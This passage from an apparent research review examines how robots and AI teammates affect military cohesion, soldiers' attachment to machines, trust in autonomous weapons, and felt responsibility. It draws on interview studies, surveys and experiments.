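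What a group's most influential members approve of seems to matter more than how close the group is. Bell's soldiers became more restrained when comrades objected, while Browning's policemen moved towards murder when others in their unit took part. Formal rules don't always give soldiers a clear alternative to following the group. In *Mixed Messages*, Joyce (2021) argued that American training teaches foreign armies to respect human rights and to obey civilian authority, two norms that can conflict. In a 2022 article, Joyce proposed that soldiers caught between these norms fall back on cohesion and do what serves the group.

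Armies have tried to change what soldiers think loyalty requires. In 2013, after a series of sexual abuse scandals, the Australian Army added "respect" to its official values of courage, initiative and teamwork. Its chief, Lieutenant General David Morrison, told soldiers that bullies who humiliated their comrades were cowards, as were those who stood by and watched. He tried to make standing by seem disloyal, rather than asking soldiers to put the law above their mates. Soldiers of all ranks in Bell's surveys said army values influenced their behaviour, though people readily say that about values they have been taught to recite.

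Confronting a comrade is also harder than disapproving of one. *Confronting Coworkers* (2020), a study of Dutch military personnel, examined whether role models, attitudes, expectations and people's confidence in their ability to speak up predict whether they would do so. A sergeant can influence all of these by speaking up in front of the squad and not punishing others who do.

This probably matters most just after a death in the unit, when loyalty gives soldiers a reason for revenge, as it may have done at Haditha. David Kilcullen, a military expert whom Terry and McQuinn interviewed, advised that the unit's own leader should repeat the rules of restraint as soon as possible after a death. He thought a later debriefing by an army psychologist did not have the same effect.

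## Do soldiers treat machines as comrades?

If soldiers see a machine as a comrade, they might take risks for it or want revenge when the enemy destroys it. The best evidence comes from bomb-disposal technicians who relied on robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. These robots were remote-controlled tools rather than machine teammates, but they went into danger ahead of the team, and some were lost.

### Bomb-disposal robots

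For the doctoral dissertation *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel, 22 men and one woman, with an average of 13 years' service. In a questionnaire, all 23 defined a robot as a tool, a device, a machine or something mechanical, but many had named theirs. Carpenter changed the names of both people and robots. One sergeant's team called its robot Elly, and he used endearments to coax it through delicate jobs and washed it afterwards. Another team often slept in its truck with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest man named it Danielle so he would have "a woman to cuddle with". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on names for its replacements.

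Much of this was joking by people who were bored and lonely. Jed, a senior Navy man, had served with a young team that named its robots and an older team that never thought to do so.

Losing a robot hurt a little. An airman called Ben described a sense of loss, but far less than he would feel if a friend were wounded. The day after a colleague's robot was blown up, someone put up a sign with the man's name on it that read "Why did you kill me?" Jed remembered being angry and then slightly melancholy, but mostly glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not one of the team.

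Several technicians described the robot as an extension of their own hands, and some said they could tell who was driving one by the way it moved. This is a kind of attachment, but not comradeship, because a comrade is someone other than oneself. By contrast, they described anyone who wore the bomb-disposal patch as family, and they trusted colleagues to argue with them about how to tackle a bomb. Carpenter concluded that the technicians' model of good human teamwork did not carry over to their robots.

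Carpenter also asked soldiers whether danger to a robot had ever affected their decisions, and reported that it had not. One soldier answered "yes and no". He would always send the robot rather than a person, but after four months with one he didn't want to learn the quirks of another.

I find this credible, because the choice was usually between risking the robot and risking a teammate, and only an extraordinary attachment would lead someone to risk the teammate. It is weaker evidence about cases where saving the robot would harm somebody outside the team. For example, technicians reluctant to risk their robot might blow up a bomb where it lay, next to a family's house, instead of having the robot take it apart. Carpenter's question did not distinguish such cases. The study was also small, and Carpenter could not watch the teams at work, so the evidence is limited to technicians' own accounts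 of their decisions.

Carpenter still worried about what would happen when military robots looked more like people or animals. She told Armstrong in *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* that people who feel attached to something will let it affect their decisions.

### The robot funeral at Taji

The best-known story about soldiers and robots comes from an anonymous comment on Reddit. In September 2013, PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* covered Carpenter's work and set off several discussions among military users of the site. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* records a comment from one of them, in which a user called mastersterling wrote that some infantrymen had lost a MARCbot, a small robot with a camera on a mast. The user said they had awarded it a Purple Heart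 and a Bronze Star and buried it with a 21-gun salute at Taji, a base north of Baghdad, but gave no date, unit or name for the robot. The user also wrote that some people "got upset about it", which seems to mean that they objected to the ceremony.

The story grew as others repeated it. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* turned it into a general claim that American robots had received Purple Hearts and gun salutes. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* moved it from Taji to Tajikistan. In González's *Requiem for a War Robot* (2022), the robot is called Boomer, a bugler plays "Taps" in 114-degree heat, and the awards date from 2013. American combat troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, so 2013 is probably the year of the Reddit comment. González also quotes a Marine about a robot that kept driving itself into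 ditches, and the quote nearly matches another Reddit comment that Schroeder had reproduced. González may have spoken to the same man.

Something like a funeral may well have taken place, because a similar claim predates the comment. According to the Oklahoma Gazette, P. W. Singer, who had just published a book on military robots, told the website LiveScience in 2009 that several units had given their robots promotions, Purple Hearts and a military funeral. Singer also told of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to fetch a disabled robot, a story quoted in the forum post *Robots, Psychology, and War* (2009). These accounts are also second-hand. Better evidence for the mock honours comes from Sergeant Michael Maxson, whom Reason's *Do Androids Dream They Hear Electric Men and Monkeys in the Jungle* quotes by name and unit. His company promoted a robot to staff sergeant and gave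 it three "purple hearts".

None of this shows how common such ceremonies were or how seriously anyone took them. Other soldiers hated their robots. The Marine González quotes said his team eventually drove the faulty one deliberately onto a bomb's pressure plate.

### What soldiers want from a machine

Surveys reach more people than Carpenter could, but most measure trust or willingness to serve, not comradeship. For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Galliott and Wyatt surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They asked whether the trainees would deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots, and described robots with four levels of independence.

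When a human controlled every function, only 3.3 per cent of respondents were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy beside the robot. That rose to 6 per cent when the robot, still under human control, could perform some preprogrammed functions. When the robot could decide to use force according to preprogrammed rules in a set area, 51.7 per cent remained willing or somewhat willing. Willingness was lowest for a robot that could apply force independently. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy beside it was 41.9 per cent in the Navy, 48.2 per cent in the Army and 50 per cent in the Air Force, or slightly under half overall, and many of the others were undecided. Galliott and Wyatt therefore overstate their result when they write that most respondents would not deploy beside such a robot.

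Human comrades make decisions, but these trainees became warier as the robot made more decisions. They seem to have wanted dependable equipment rather than a comrade. More than 80 per cent rated safety and accuracy as important to their view of deploying with robots, while 45.4 per cent said the same of the effect on unit cohesion. Nearly all were between 18 and 24 and had yet to command a platoon, so they may not have known how much cohesion would matter to them.

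Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed and interviewed American ground troops who call in air strikes about crewed aircraft and drones. When a mission carried a high risk for both the aircrew and the troops on the ground, 63 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft, according to a critical reply in War on the Rocks. The researchers distinguished confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one for it. They concluded that the troops wanted "pilots with skin in the game", according to another reply in War on the Rocks. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) returns to the subject.

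The troops' choice between crewed jets and drones bears directly on comradeship because both had human pilots, but only the jet pilots were in danger. The comparison is imperfect, since crewed jets and drones also differ in speed, weapons and what their crews can see.

The critics reasonably objected that hardly any of the respondents can have faced the situation in the question, because insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan seldom posed much threat to aircraft. The same reply argued that controllers who regularly work with drones treat them like any other aircraft. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (CNAS, 2018) likewise argued that troops will learn to trust drones. Experience may well increase confidence that drones work, but it is less obvious that it would make a pilot thousands of miles away seem to share the danger.

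Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has since run experiments on the question. For *Trust but verify* (Modern War Institute, 2024), Lushenko varied nine features of imaginary AI-enhanced weapons, such as their purpose and who oversaw them, and asked American service members whether they would partner with them. On the whole, they were sceptical about teaming with machines in a war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulation around it. People judge equipment by such criteria but would rarely judge a friend by them. The most recent of these studies, *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), used answers that officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges gave in October 2023. It concerned AI for strategic decisions, which is very different from a robot in a squad.

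### Robots on one's own team

Laboratory studies of civilians suggest the opposite. In *Our Robots, Our Team*, Fraune (2020) tested 81 students at New Mexico State University, four at a time, in two teams, each with two students and two robots. Everyone, including the robots, wore a coloured armband. The players then went to separate rooms and guessed the prices of items such as couches and watches, and the team whose average guess was closest won the round.

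After each round, one member of the winning team set the volume of a noise blast for each of the eight players, including themselves. Fraune used the volume to measure willingness to harm. The levels supposedly ran from 80 to 135 decibels, and the students saw a chart that marked 120 as the threshold of pain. No two players could receive the same level. In reality, no blast exceeded 100 decibels, the computer generated the other players' guesses, and every student set the volumes four times.

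The students favoured their own team over the other and humans over robots, but team mattered more, so they treated robots on their own team better than humans on the other. Some students had met humanoid robots that introduced themselves in English, and they treated their robots more like people than did students who had met beeping, wheeled discs.

Smith and Šabanović (2024) reported in *Ties That Bind* that students in Japan also favoured the humans and robots on their own side over their opponents. Four experiments in *Empathy and Schadenfreude in Human–Robot Teams* (2021) tested whether people feel more empathy for a robot teammate than for an opponent, and whether they enjoy an opponent's misfortune. The bias towards teammates appeared both in teams with robots and in all-human teams.

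Fraune's experiment can't show that a machine comrade would harden soldiers against outsiders, mainly because every team included robots. To find out whether robots make people harsher towards outsiders, researchers would have to compare these teams with all-human ones. The rules also forced the students to rank the players. They could have kept all eight at or below 115 decibels, but someone had to get the loudest noise. Fraune had also told the students that the robots heard much as humans do and found the noise comparably unpleasant, so they may have seen sparing a robot as sparing something that suffers.

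The outsiders were also opponents in a game, while soldiers deal with civilians and allies as well as enemies. Between 83 and 89 per cent of the Australian trainees rated protecting civilians, allies and their own forces as an important benefit of autonomous systems, but fewer than 12 per cent said the same of reducing harm to enemy combatants. If attachment to machines does make soldiers harsher, captured and wounded enemies may therefore be at greater risk than civilians.

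Attachment to robots would most likely weaken soldiers' restraint by making them angry when one is destroyed. Jed's account is reassuring because his anger gave way to relief that nobody had been hurt. Fraune writes that squads that bonded with their bomb-disposal robots hesitated to send them into danger, but Carpenter's interviewees denied that they hesitated. Soldiers who saw the robot as expendable would have little reason to avenge it.

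### What a comrade gives

Human comrades share risks, make sacrifices for one another, return loyalty and would be ashamed to fail in front of each other.

A robot at the front faces the same fire as the soldiers near it, but it has no life to lose and, as far as anyone knows, no fear of death. It also did not choose to be there, unlike the journalists who rode with American units in Iraq. If troops hesitate over a drone because its human pilot is safe, they are unlikely to consider a robot brave for being at the front.

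Jed spoke of a robot that had "given its life" to save him. Its destruction may have saved him, but he or a teammate had sent it, and the robot did not intend to sacrifice itself. Another technician said the whole reason for using robots was that they were expendable. Nobody in these interviews talked about a human teammate that way.

Soldiers may take risks for a robot, but often to protect themselves. A National Guardsman called Wade kept his robot, Fido, clean and charged because "if something happened to the robot, well then, it was your turn" to approach the bomb. The soldier who ran 164 feet under fire might have given the same explanation. This motive resembles the self-interested loyalty that Moskos found in Vietnam.

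Carpenter thought the lack of reciprocity might be an important reason the technicians kept classing their robots as tools. Newer machines could differ most in this respect. A robot that speaks, remembers a soldier's name and asks after a wounded friend would at least return social signals, and Fraune's students responded to something much simpler. Some soldiers might come to believe that a machine cared whether they lived. If Marshall was right about the presumed presence of a comrade, that belief could steady them under fire whether or not it was true.

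It is harder for a machine to make soldiers feel shame. The embarrassment technicians felt when a robot failed was in front of other people, and some told Carpenter that a malfunction reflected badly on them, according to Armstrong. The team leader usually then had to put on the bomb suit and walk up to the device, and the operator could feel responsible for putting the leader in that position, as Carpenter explained to the University of Washington Magazine.

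This limits how much a machine comrade could restrain soldiers. Comrades' objections swayed the soldiers in Bell's experiments, but a machine's objections would sway only soldiers who cared what it thought of them. Carpenter's technicians could be fond of a robot without caring about its opinion of them, because it plainly had no opinions.

### Working dogs

The general who compared robots to working dogs chose the closest precedent, because soldiers have long served beside dogs. The US military classes both dogs and robots as equipment. Dog handlers reject this classification, and a spokesman for the base at Lackland, Texas, told a reporter that a soldier can walk away from a damaged tank but not from a dog. Carpenter quotes a Marine's letter from the Second World War to a family who had lent their pet to the military. The Marine wrote that Tubby had died without a whimper and was buried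 in the Marine cemetery, under a cross that gave his rank as corporal.

Such honours have continued, and named people have vouched for them. The Greenfield Daily Reporter described a funeral in Indiana for Sergeant Hoss, a Labrador that had searched for explosives in Iraq for two years. An honour guard knelt to give his handler, Kyle Hodges, a folded flag, and Hodges wept. By contrast, nobody has named a mourner at Taji. Campaigners have also pressed the military to stop classing dogs as equipment so that they receive proper care in retirement.

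A dog feels pain and fear, so it shares its handler's danger in a way that a robot does not, and it returns affection. Soldiers can bond with animals quickly. *Funeral Rituals For Robot Dogs*, by athertonkd, cites the writer Kate Darling's account of First World War conscripts who had no previous experience of horses but repeatedly risked injury to get theirs out of a burning building. Darling expects people to treat robots like living things too, however much others argue against it.

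A dog does not judge what its handler does to a prisoner, and will presumably obey an order to frighten one. At Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, American soldiers used dogs to terrify detainees, and courts martial convicted two of the handlers in 2006. The Army's investigation commended a Navy handler, William Kimbro, for refusing to take part in improper interrogations despite heavy pressure.

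## Do machine teammates weaken the bonds between the humans?

A robot can leave a soldier with less time around the rest of the squad, even if the soldier sees it only as a tool. It may take a friend's place in the squad, or keep its operator in a dugout a mile from everyone else. It might also bring people closer by giving them a job to do together. To find out, researchers would have to follow mixed units and similar all-human ones for months and ask the soldiers about each other. Nobody seems to have done so. The US Army Research Laboratory has come closest, but every crew in its main studies had a machine, so those studies can't show how the same people would have felt about each other without one.

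### Crews that share a robot

Wingman was a US Army project to develop an armed robotic vehicle that soldiers command from another vehicle. A full crew has five people: a commander, the crewed vehicle's driver, the operator of its long-range sensor, the robot's driver and the robot's gunner. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, tried the system in a simulator with West Point cadets. Two cadets in each crew served as the robot's driver and gunner. The crewed vehicle's driver and sensor operator were simulated, and one of the researchers, a retired master gunner, played the commander. Twelve pairs of cadets produced usable data.

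The robot's software could follow a route, help find targets and keep the gun pointed at them, but the cadet at the gun decided whether to fire. After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five engagements each. Targets stayed in view for 100 seconds in the first exercise and for 50 seconds, the Army's normal limit, in the second. The researchers scored the shooting and gave the cadets questionnaires about trust, readiness, stress and workload. They also filmed the cadets' faces, recorded their voices and used wristbands to measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

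These measures often conflicted. The researchers expected the crews to shoot better with twice as much time, but the average scores were 61 and 65 out of 100, a difference that could be chance. Every pair did the slower exercise first, so practice may have made up for the tighter time limit. The gunners reported a heavier workload and more distress than the robot drivers, yet the drivers' heart rates rose further above their resting level. Schaefer and colleagues suggested that steering safely had kept the drivers constantly alert, but they also suggested that the drivers' faces showed so little emotion because the drivers had very little to do.

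The heart data were hard to interpret for another reason. Variation in the interval between heartbeats usually shrinks under strain. It grew in both roles, which Schaefer and colleagues took as a possible sign that partners were becoming familiar with each other, but elsewhere in the same report they treat a fall in this variation as a sign of relaxation.

Some disagreement was inevitable because the questionnaire records what people think afterwards, the score records whether the shots hit, and the wristband records arousal, which can come from effort, fear or enjoyment. Two strangers and two old friends might produce similar results on all three.

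The researchers' main evidence of cohesion was that the cadets' answers about readiness, confidence and trust correlated with one another. But the reported correlations are between different questions answered by cadets in the same role. They show that a gunner who felt confident about one thing tended to feel confident about others, which doesn't mean that the gunner and the driver felt alike, let alone close. The researchers also couldn't study who talked to whom, because most of the talk was the commander's instructions.

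The Army Research Laboratory's press release *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (2020) described crew members and AI agents that had "demonstrated trust and cohesion". The more solid result is that the cadets' confidence in their team's ability to operate the vehicle rose by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale between the practice run and the second exercise. Operating a machine together may well build something like task cohesion, but so might learning any unfamiliar job with a partner, and these partners had known the job for about an hour.

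Soldiers who used real robots were much less enthusiastic. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied a platoon that tested armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight soldiers drove and fired the robots from inside crewed armoured vehicles, and four others ran the crewed vehicles. On a seven-point scale, the drivers' average rating of the robots' trustworthiness was 1.6 and the gunners' was 3.5, both below the neutral score of 4. Even after substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand that the software could have done. Three of the four robot crews nevertheless scored at least 600 of a possible 700 points in live firing.

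Those crews evidently worked well together without much faith in their machines. The machines' faults may even have helped, since soldiers often bond by complaining about bad equipment, but the researchers did not measure closeness. They noticed that the gunners distrusted the robots' self-driving without having used it. Brewer and colleagues thought the drivers might have passed on their doubts. If so, soldiers learn what to think of a machine partly from each other, and a close crew may agree to reject one.

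The trial also showed that working with robots can leave some soldiers out. The soldiers running the crewed vehicles had little to do with the robots during the shooting, and they rated the equipment lower than the robot crews did. Sharing a robot can strengthen commitment to a joint task only among people who have a part in that task. Brewer and colleagues wanted to give the soldiers in the crewed vehicles a real part, such as guarding the others or taking over a weapon.

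### What the Army's cohesion scale measures

Standard cohesion questionnaires were written for human teams, so the laboratory tried to make one for teams with machines. Neubauer, Lakhmani and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Cohesion in Human-Autonomy Teams*, adapted 134 statements from existing questionnaires. Eleven experts judged the importance of each, which cut the list to 82. These covered thirteen aspects of cohesion, including commitment to the task, liking for other members, pride, morale, and the team's ability to learn from mistakes.

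The researchers then tested the statements on 294 West Point cadets. The pandemic ruled out laboratory sessions and few real human-robot teams existed, so the cadets watched clips from the animated series *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. They imagined belonging to teams of humans and robots, some of which worked well together while others did not. After each clip, they rated their agreement with statements about one or more aspects of cohesion and answered ten questions from an established scale.

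Nine statements passed well enough for Neubauer and colleagues to recommend them:

- Four concern complementarity, or how well the members' different skills fit together. People who agree with them think that members' skills combine well, that teammates rely on their own particular skills, that the machine is good at things they are bad at, and that members make up for one another's weaknesses.
- Three concern morale. One is "I do not like how human and autonomous team members work together", where agreement lowers the score.
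- One says that leaders understand what the team can do.
- One says that the team learns from the challenges it faces.

None of the nine recommended statements is about closeness between the humans. The 82 statements included "The members of my team are close to one another" and one saying that human and autonomous members care what happens to each other, which is what the American soldiers in Iraq meant by trust. The researchers recommended neither. They also left out six statements about liking the team or belonging to it, though they thought these worth further research.

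Friendship may still matter in mixed teams. Cadets who said they liked a team also tended to say they enjoyed its company, so their answers were consistent. But the statements seemed to mean something different when the team on the screen was united than when it was divided. The scores might therefore show which team cadets liked more, but not by how much.

The test had other weaknesses. The established scale used for comparison did not fit the structure its designers had proposed. Nearly a quarter of the cadets rated the divided teams at least as cohesive as the united ones, possibly because they were bored by answering the same ten questions from that scale 18 times. According to the detailed results, one of the nine recommended statements, about learning from challenges, failed a test of whether its meaning stayed constant. Berg, Neubauer and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric Properties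 of Team Resilience and Team Complementarity*, a shorter account of the same research, warned that the group of statements containing this one might be too problematic to use.

The scale therefore mainly measures whether people think the combination of humans and machines works. Their view of this may affect how they treat one another. Berg and colleagues expect members with different skills to be less prone to groupthink, the tendency of close groups to agree too easily. But a soldier who admired the robot and disliked half the squad could still get a high score. To learn whether a machine weakens human ties, an army would have to ask separate questions about the other soldiers and about the machine, both before and after the machine arrived.

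### When the robot joins the conversation

Soldiers make friends largely by talking, and experiments on civilians show that a robot can change how much the people around it talk to each other. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 153 people played a tablet game in groups of three, each group with a small humanoid robot. They built railway routes over 30 rounds, and a round succeeded only if all three people and the robot did their part. At the end of each round, some robots made a remark that showed vulnerability, such as admitting a mistake or telling a joke, some made a neutral comment about the game, and the rest stayed silent.

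People in the groups with a vulnerable robot talked for 254 seconds each over the whole game, compared with 124 in the neutral groups and 120 in the silent ones. Of the time they spent addressing a particular teammate, 88 per cent went to another human. The time they spent replying to each other also grew faster during the game than it did in the neutral groups. Afterwards they described their groups as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive.

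The robots soldiers use now are much more like the neutral or silent ones. A vehicle that reports a possible target gives information about the task, as the neutral robot did. People working with a neutral robot talked no more than people working with a silent one, but they shared the talking more evenly. If the finding carries over to a squad, such a machine might get the quieter members to speak up without making the squad talk more overall.

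It is doubtful how much of this would carry over to military units. Nearly three-quarters of the players hardly knew the others in their group, and a robot that helps people get acquainted is less useful to soldiers who have lived together for months. Since every group had a robot, the experiment also can't show whether three people with a robot talk more than three or four people without one.

A robot's remarks may affect what people are willing to admit. *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability* (Sebo, Traeger and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment with 35 groups of three. When the robot made vulnerable remarks, people were more likely to explain their own mistakes to the group and to console others who had made one. A unit that checks its own conduct needs people to do both, but admitting to wounding a civilian is much harder than admitting to misplacing a piece of railway in an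 experiment.

Robots can also intervene in quarrels, with less predictable results. Jung, Martelaro and Hinds (2015), in *Using Robots to Moderate Team Conflict*, gave 57 teams a problem to solve. Each team had two genuine participants and an actor, who criticised either the others' work or the others personally. In some teams a robot then tried to repair the damage. The researchers expected this to ease the conflict, but after a personal attack it made people more aware of the conflict, which groups otherwise tended to suppress. Unlike strangers in a laboratory, soldiers must go on living together. They might settle the quarrel once someone had named it, or they might resent it for weeks.

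People who work only with a machine talk about different things. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral ran a field experiment in which 2,310 people made advertisements for a think tank with either a human or an AI partner. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reported that people with AI partners communicated 137 per cent more but sent 23 per cent fewer social messages. They also produced 60 per cent more per person.

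This result is good for an advertising agency but more worrying for a squad, because the messages that became rarer were the kind that turn partners into friends. However, the experiment did not show people withdrawing from other humans, since those with an AI partner had no human teammate to talk to. The closest military equivalent would be a soldier who spent the day operating a robot alone instead of sharing a position with a buddy. That soldier might talk to the others less at night out of habit, or much more out of loneliness.

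### From nine soldiers to six

When three robots replace three soldiers in a squad of nine, the number of human pairs falls from 36 to 15, a drop of 58 per cent. Three of the 21 lost pairs were between departing soldiers, and the other 18 were between a departing soldier and one who stays. Each remaining soldier has five possible friends in the squad instead of eight, a smaller drop of 38 per cent.

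A soldier who needs only one buddy has plenty of choice among five others. The six may also get to know each other better, since a soldier who divides an evening's conversation equally among five people instead of eight has 60 per cent more time for each.

When one soldier is killed, a smaller squad loses a larger share of its bonds. A squad of nine loses 8 of its 36 pairs, or 22 per cent, while a squad of six loses 5 of its 15, or 33 per cent. But armies send robots forward to reduce such losses. An all-human squad of nine that loses three soldiers to enemy fire also has 15 pairs left, and the survivors are mourning three friends. In a war with heavy casualties, the fair comparison is between six soldiers with robots and the number who would be left in an all-human squad after a few weeks.

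The count doesn't measure how close any two soldiers are or predict whether the six will fight less well or treat prisoners worse, although fewer humans will be present to witness a crime. It also doesn't account for where the other three soldiers go. If they operate the robots from a command post, all 36 pairs still exist, but 18 of them now depend on a radio link.

The robots might offset some of the loss by giving soldiers more time and attention for each other. This did not clearly happen at Fort Carson, because the soldiers were slow to use the automation and did much of the work by hand. More dependable machines could help more, but the benefit would depend on which jobs they took over.

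Suppose, for example, that a squad always keeps two people awake on watch, which takes 48 hours of work a day. Nine soldiers would each do 5 hours 20 minutes, and six would each do 8 hours. If a robot with good sensors took one of the two positions, the six would each do only 4 hours and could sleep more than the nine, but each would keep watch alone. Boredom in pairs helped the soldiers in Iraq make friends, so the robot would give the squad more rest but remove one of the settings where friendships form. Nobody has measured whether the extra rest is worth the loss, and the soldiers would have to give up some of it to charge and repair the robot.

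### Distance, hardship and leaders

Operators who work far from the rest of their unit have less chance to form such ties. In *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale*, Berntsen, Kischel and Husmann (2025) look at Ukraine's drone war and earlier changes in military technology. They distinguish combat morale, a soldier's willingness to fight under extreme conditions, from service morale, the long-term commitment to everyday duties. Drones could affect the two differently. Infantry with a friendly drone overhead may feel safer and fight with more confidence. Meanwhile, the drone's operator often works in isolation under a heavy workload, watches people die in close detail and lacks the support of a larger group. Other soldiers may also look down on operators as technicians.

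According to Berntsen and colleagues, operators of small drones are seldom far from the enemy, so they can face a good deal of danger with little company. The robot operators of Ukraine's NC13 unit work side by side in a command centre, where they face less danger. Remote control therefore doesn't in itself isolate people. An army decides whether its operators sit alone or together, and whether they eat, train and rest with the infantry they support.

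Berntsen and colleagues make a similar but broader claim, that a technology's effect on morale depends on how armies introduce it and on the stories people tell about it. This is plausible but hard to test, because anyone can explain a result, good or bad, by the story that went with it. Their article is conceptual. They collected no data of their own and relied on other people's reports, with little direct testimony from soldiers in Ukraine. Some of the strain they describe, such as going home after a shift with no comrades to talk to, fits crews at distant bases better than operators near the front.

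Their most encouraging example is the Canadian infantry at Flers-Courcelette in 1916, who were among the first soldiers to attack with tanks. The tanks had many technical faults, but soldiers often said the tanks gave them courage. Because the tanks advanced alongside the infantry and did not replace anyone in the platoon, they are a better precedent for adding robots to a full squad than for shrinking a squad to make room for robots.

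Robots also take over hard work that soldiers used to do together, such as carrying ammunition forward and the wounded back. Much of the research on human units suggests that shared hardship helped soldiers become friends, so friendships may form more slowly when a vehicle does the carrying. They may also form faster, since tired people quarrel and soldiers spared a long carry may have more patience with each other. No study has compared units before and after they received such a vehicle.

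Machines may change a soldier's ties to the sergeant as well as to the rest of the squad. Manjikian (2018), in *Conflict, Cohesion, and Comrades in Arms*, pointed out that armies have traditionally based their idea of leadership on honour, courage and character. Soldiers will increasingly work in pairs with robots, supervise them and perhaps take orders from them. Manjikian asked whether the traditional idea can still apply or armies need to rethink leadership altogether.

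Robots can complicate the bonds between soldiers well before they give any orders. A sergeant who sends a robot through a doorway gives up the chance to show courage by going first, but also shows the private who would have gone second that the sergeant cares whether the private lives. No researchers appear to have asked privates which matters more to them.

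## Do people feel less responsible when a machine shares the task?

A sergeant who sends a robot through a doorway has a part in whatever it does inside, but may feel less responsible than a soldier who went in and fired. Felt responsibility is how far a person regards an outcome as their own doing, regardless of any blame others or the law later assign. It matters for restraint because someone who regards a death as their own doing has more reason to avoid causing it. The evidence on how machines affect it comes from experiments with military cadets and civilians. Nobody seems to have measured it in soldiers who fought beside machines.

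### Sharing a task with other people

Even without a machine, people can feel less responsible when several of them share a task or witness an event, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else was listening went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it too.

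According to *Social Agency as a continuum*, diffusion of responsibility also makes people put less effort into group tasks, known as social loafing, and makes them more aggressive and more willing to take risks. People who commit violent crimes in groups report less guilt than those who act alone, according to *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality*. The psychologist Albert Bandura counted diffusion among the forms of moral disengagement, his term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards. Other forms include blaming orders and dehumanising victims.

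Soldiers can already blame their superiors or share blame with their comrades. They could also shift some blame to a machine, but only if they think a machine can be responsible for something.

### Timing a button press

People may not answer honestly when a researcher asks how responsible they feel for hurting someone. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome by one's own action. For example, a person presses a key, hears a tone half a second later and guesses how long the delay was. People who chose to press the key tend to guess a shorter delay than people whose finger moved because a magnetic pulse stimulated their brain. Psychologists treat the shorter guess as a sign that the person felt they had caused the tone.

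The method also detects the difference between choosing and obeying. In a 2016 experiment, Emilie Caspar and colleagues asked volunteers to give another person painful electric shocks. The volunteers guessed an average delay of 367 milliseconds when they decided for themselves and 426 milliseconds when the experimenter gave the order. Some people habitually guess high, so researchers usually convert each guess into its distance from that person's own average. The results can therefore show that someone felt more agency in one situation than in another, but not whether they felt a lot of it.

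Guesses stop being informative when the effect comes more than about four seconds after the action, so the method suits a rifle shot better than a missile that takes half a minute to arrive. Agency also differs from responsibility. A soldier can be sure of having pulled the trigger and still blame whoever gave the order.

### What training does before any machine arrives

Armies train people to follow orders, so soldiers may start with a different sense of agency than civilians. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, compared 38 first-year cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all of them men. They worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. The agent could press one key to give the other man a real shock on the hand for a little money, or another key to spare him. In some rounds the agent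 chose freely, and in others the experimenter told him which key to press. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the key press, and the agent estimated the delay.

The civilians guessed shorter delays when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The cadets' guesses were nearly the same in both cases, because they guessed longer delays than the civilians even when they chose freely. They seemed to experience their own decisions somewhat like orders. Whether a uniformed officer or a civilian ran the session made no difference.

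A second experiment compared 28 first-year cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants. Like the civilians, the senior cadets felt more agency when they chose freely than when they obeyed. The privates, who had served for about as long, showed no such difference, and neither did the first-year cadets. Caspar and colleagues suggested that officers recover a sense of agency because their training teaches them to answer for their actions and for the people they command.

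The experiments can't prove this, since the researchers compared different people at one moment and didn't follow anyone through training. The lieutenants also had master's degrees, while privates need only an elementary school certificate. The difference doesn't seem to come from the army keeping people with a strong sense of agency, because the cadets who stayed had less of it than those who dropped out.

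Officer cadets may not feel fully responsible for disobeying orders either. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that cadets who disobeyed had a lower sense of agency than civilians who did, even when they disobeyed for someone else's benefit.

Most soldiers who will work beside machine teammates are privates, who may have little sense of agency to lose. Experiments with AI advisers have so far used cadets and officers, whose training seems to strengthen their sense of agency.

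### Giving the order to a robot

In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), volunteers ordered electric shocks instead of pressing the button themselves. They were mostly civilians in their twenties, and each also took a turn as the victim. They watched live video of the victim's hand, which twitched with every shock, and of the person or device carrying out the order. As commanders, they decided freely, and either a person or a mechanical device pressed the button they had chosen. As intermediaries, they passed the experimenter's orders to the person. They earned five cents for each shock.

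In the first study, 40 people gave their orders from inside a brain scanner. Commanders ordered about 24 shocks out of a possible 60, whether through the person or the device. They rated their own responsibility at 81 per cent with the person and 82 per cent with the device, on a scale from "not responsible at all" to "fully responsible". Intermediaries rated theirs at 56 per cent. The scans showed no difference between the three jobs in how the brain responded to the victim's pain, but only 23 people had usable scans, so the study could have reliably detected only a very large difference.

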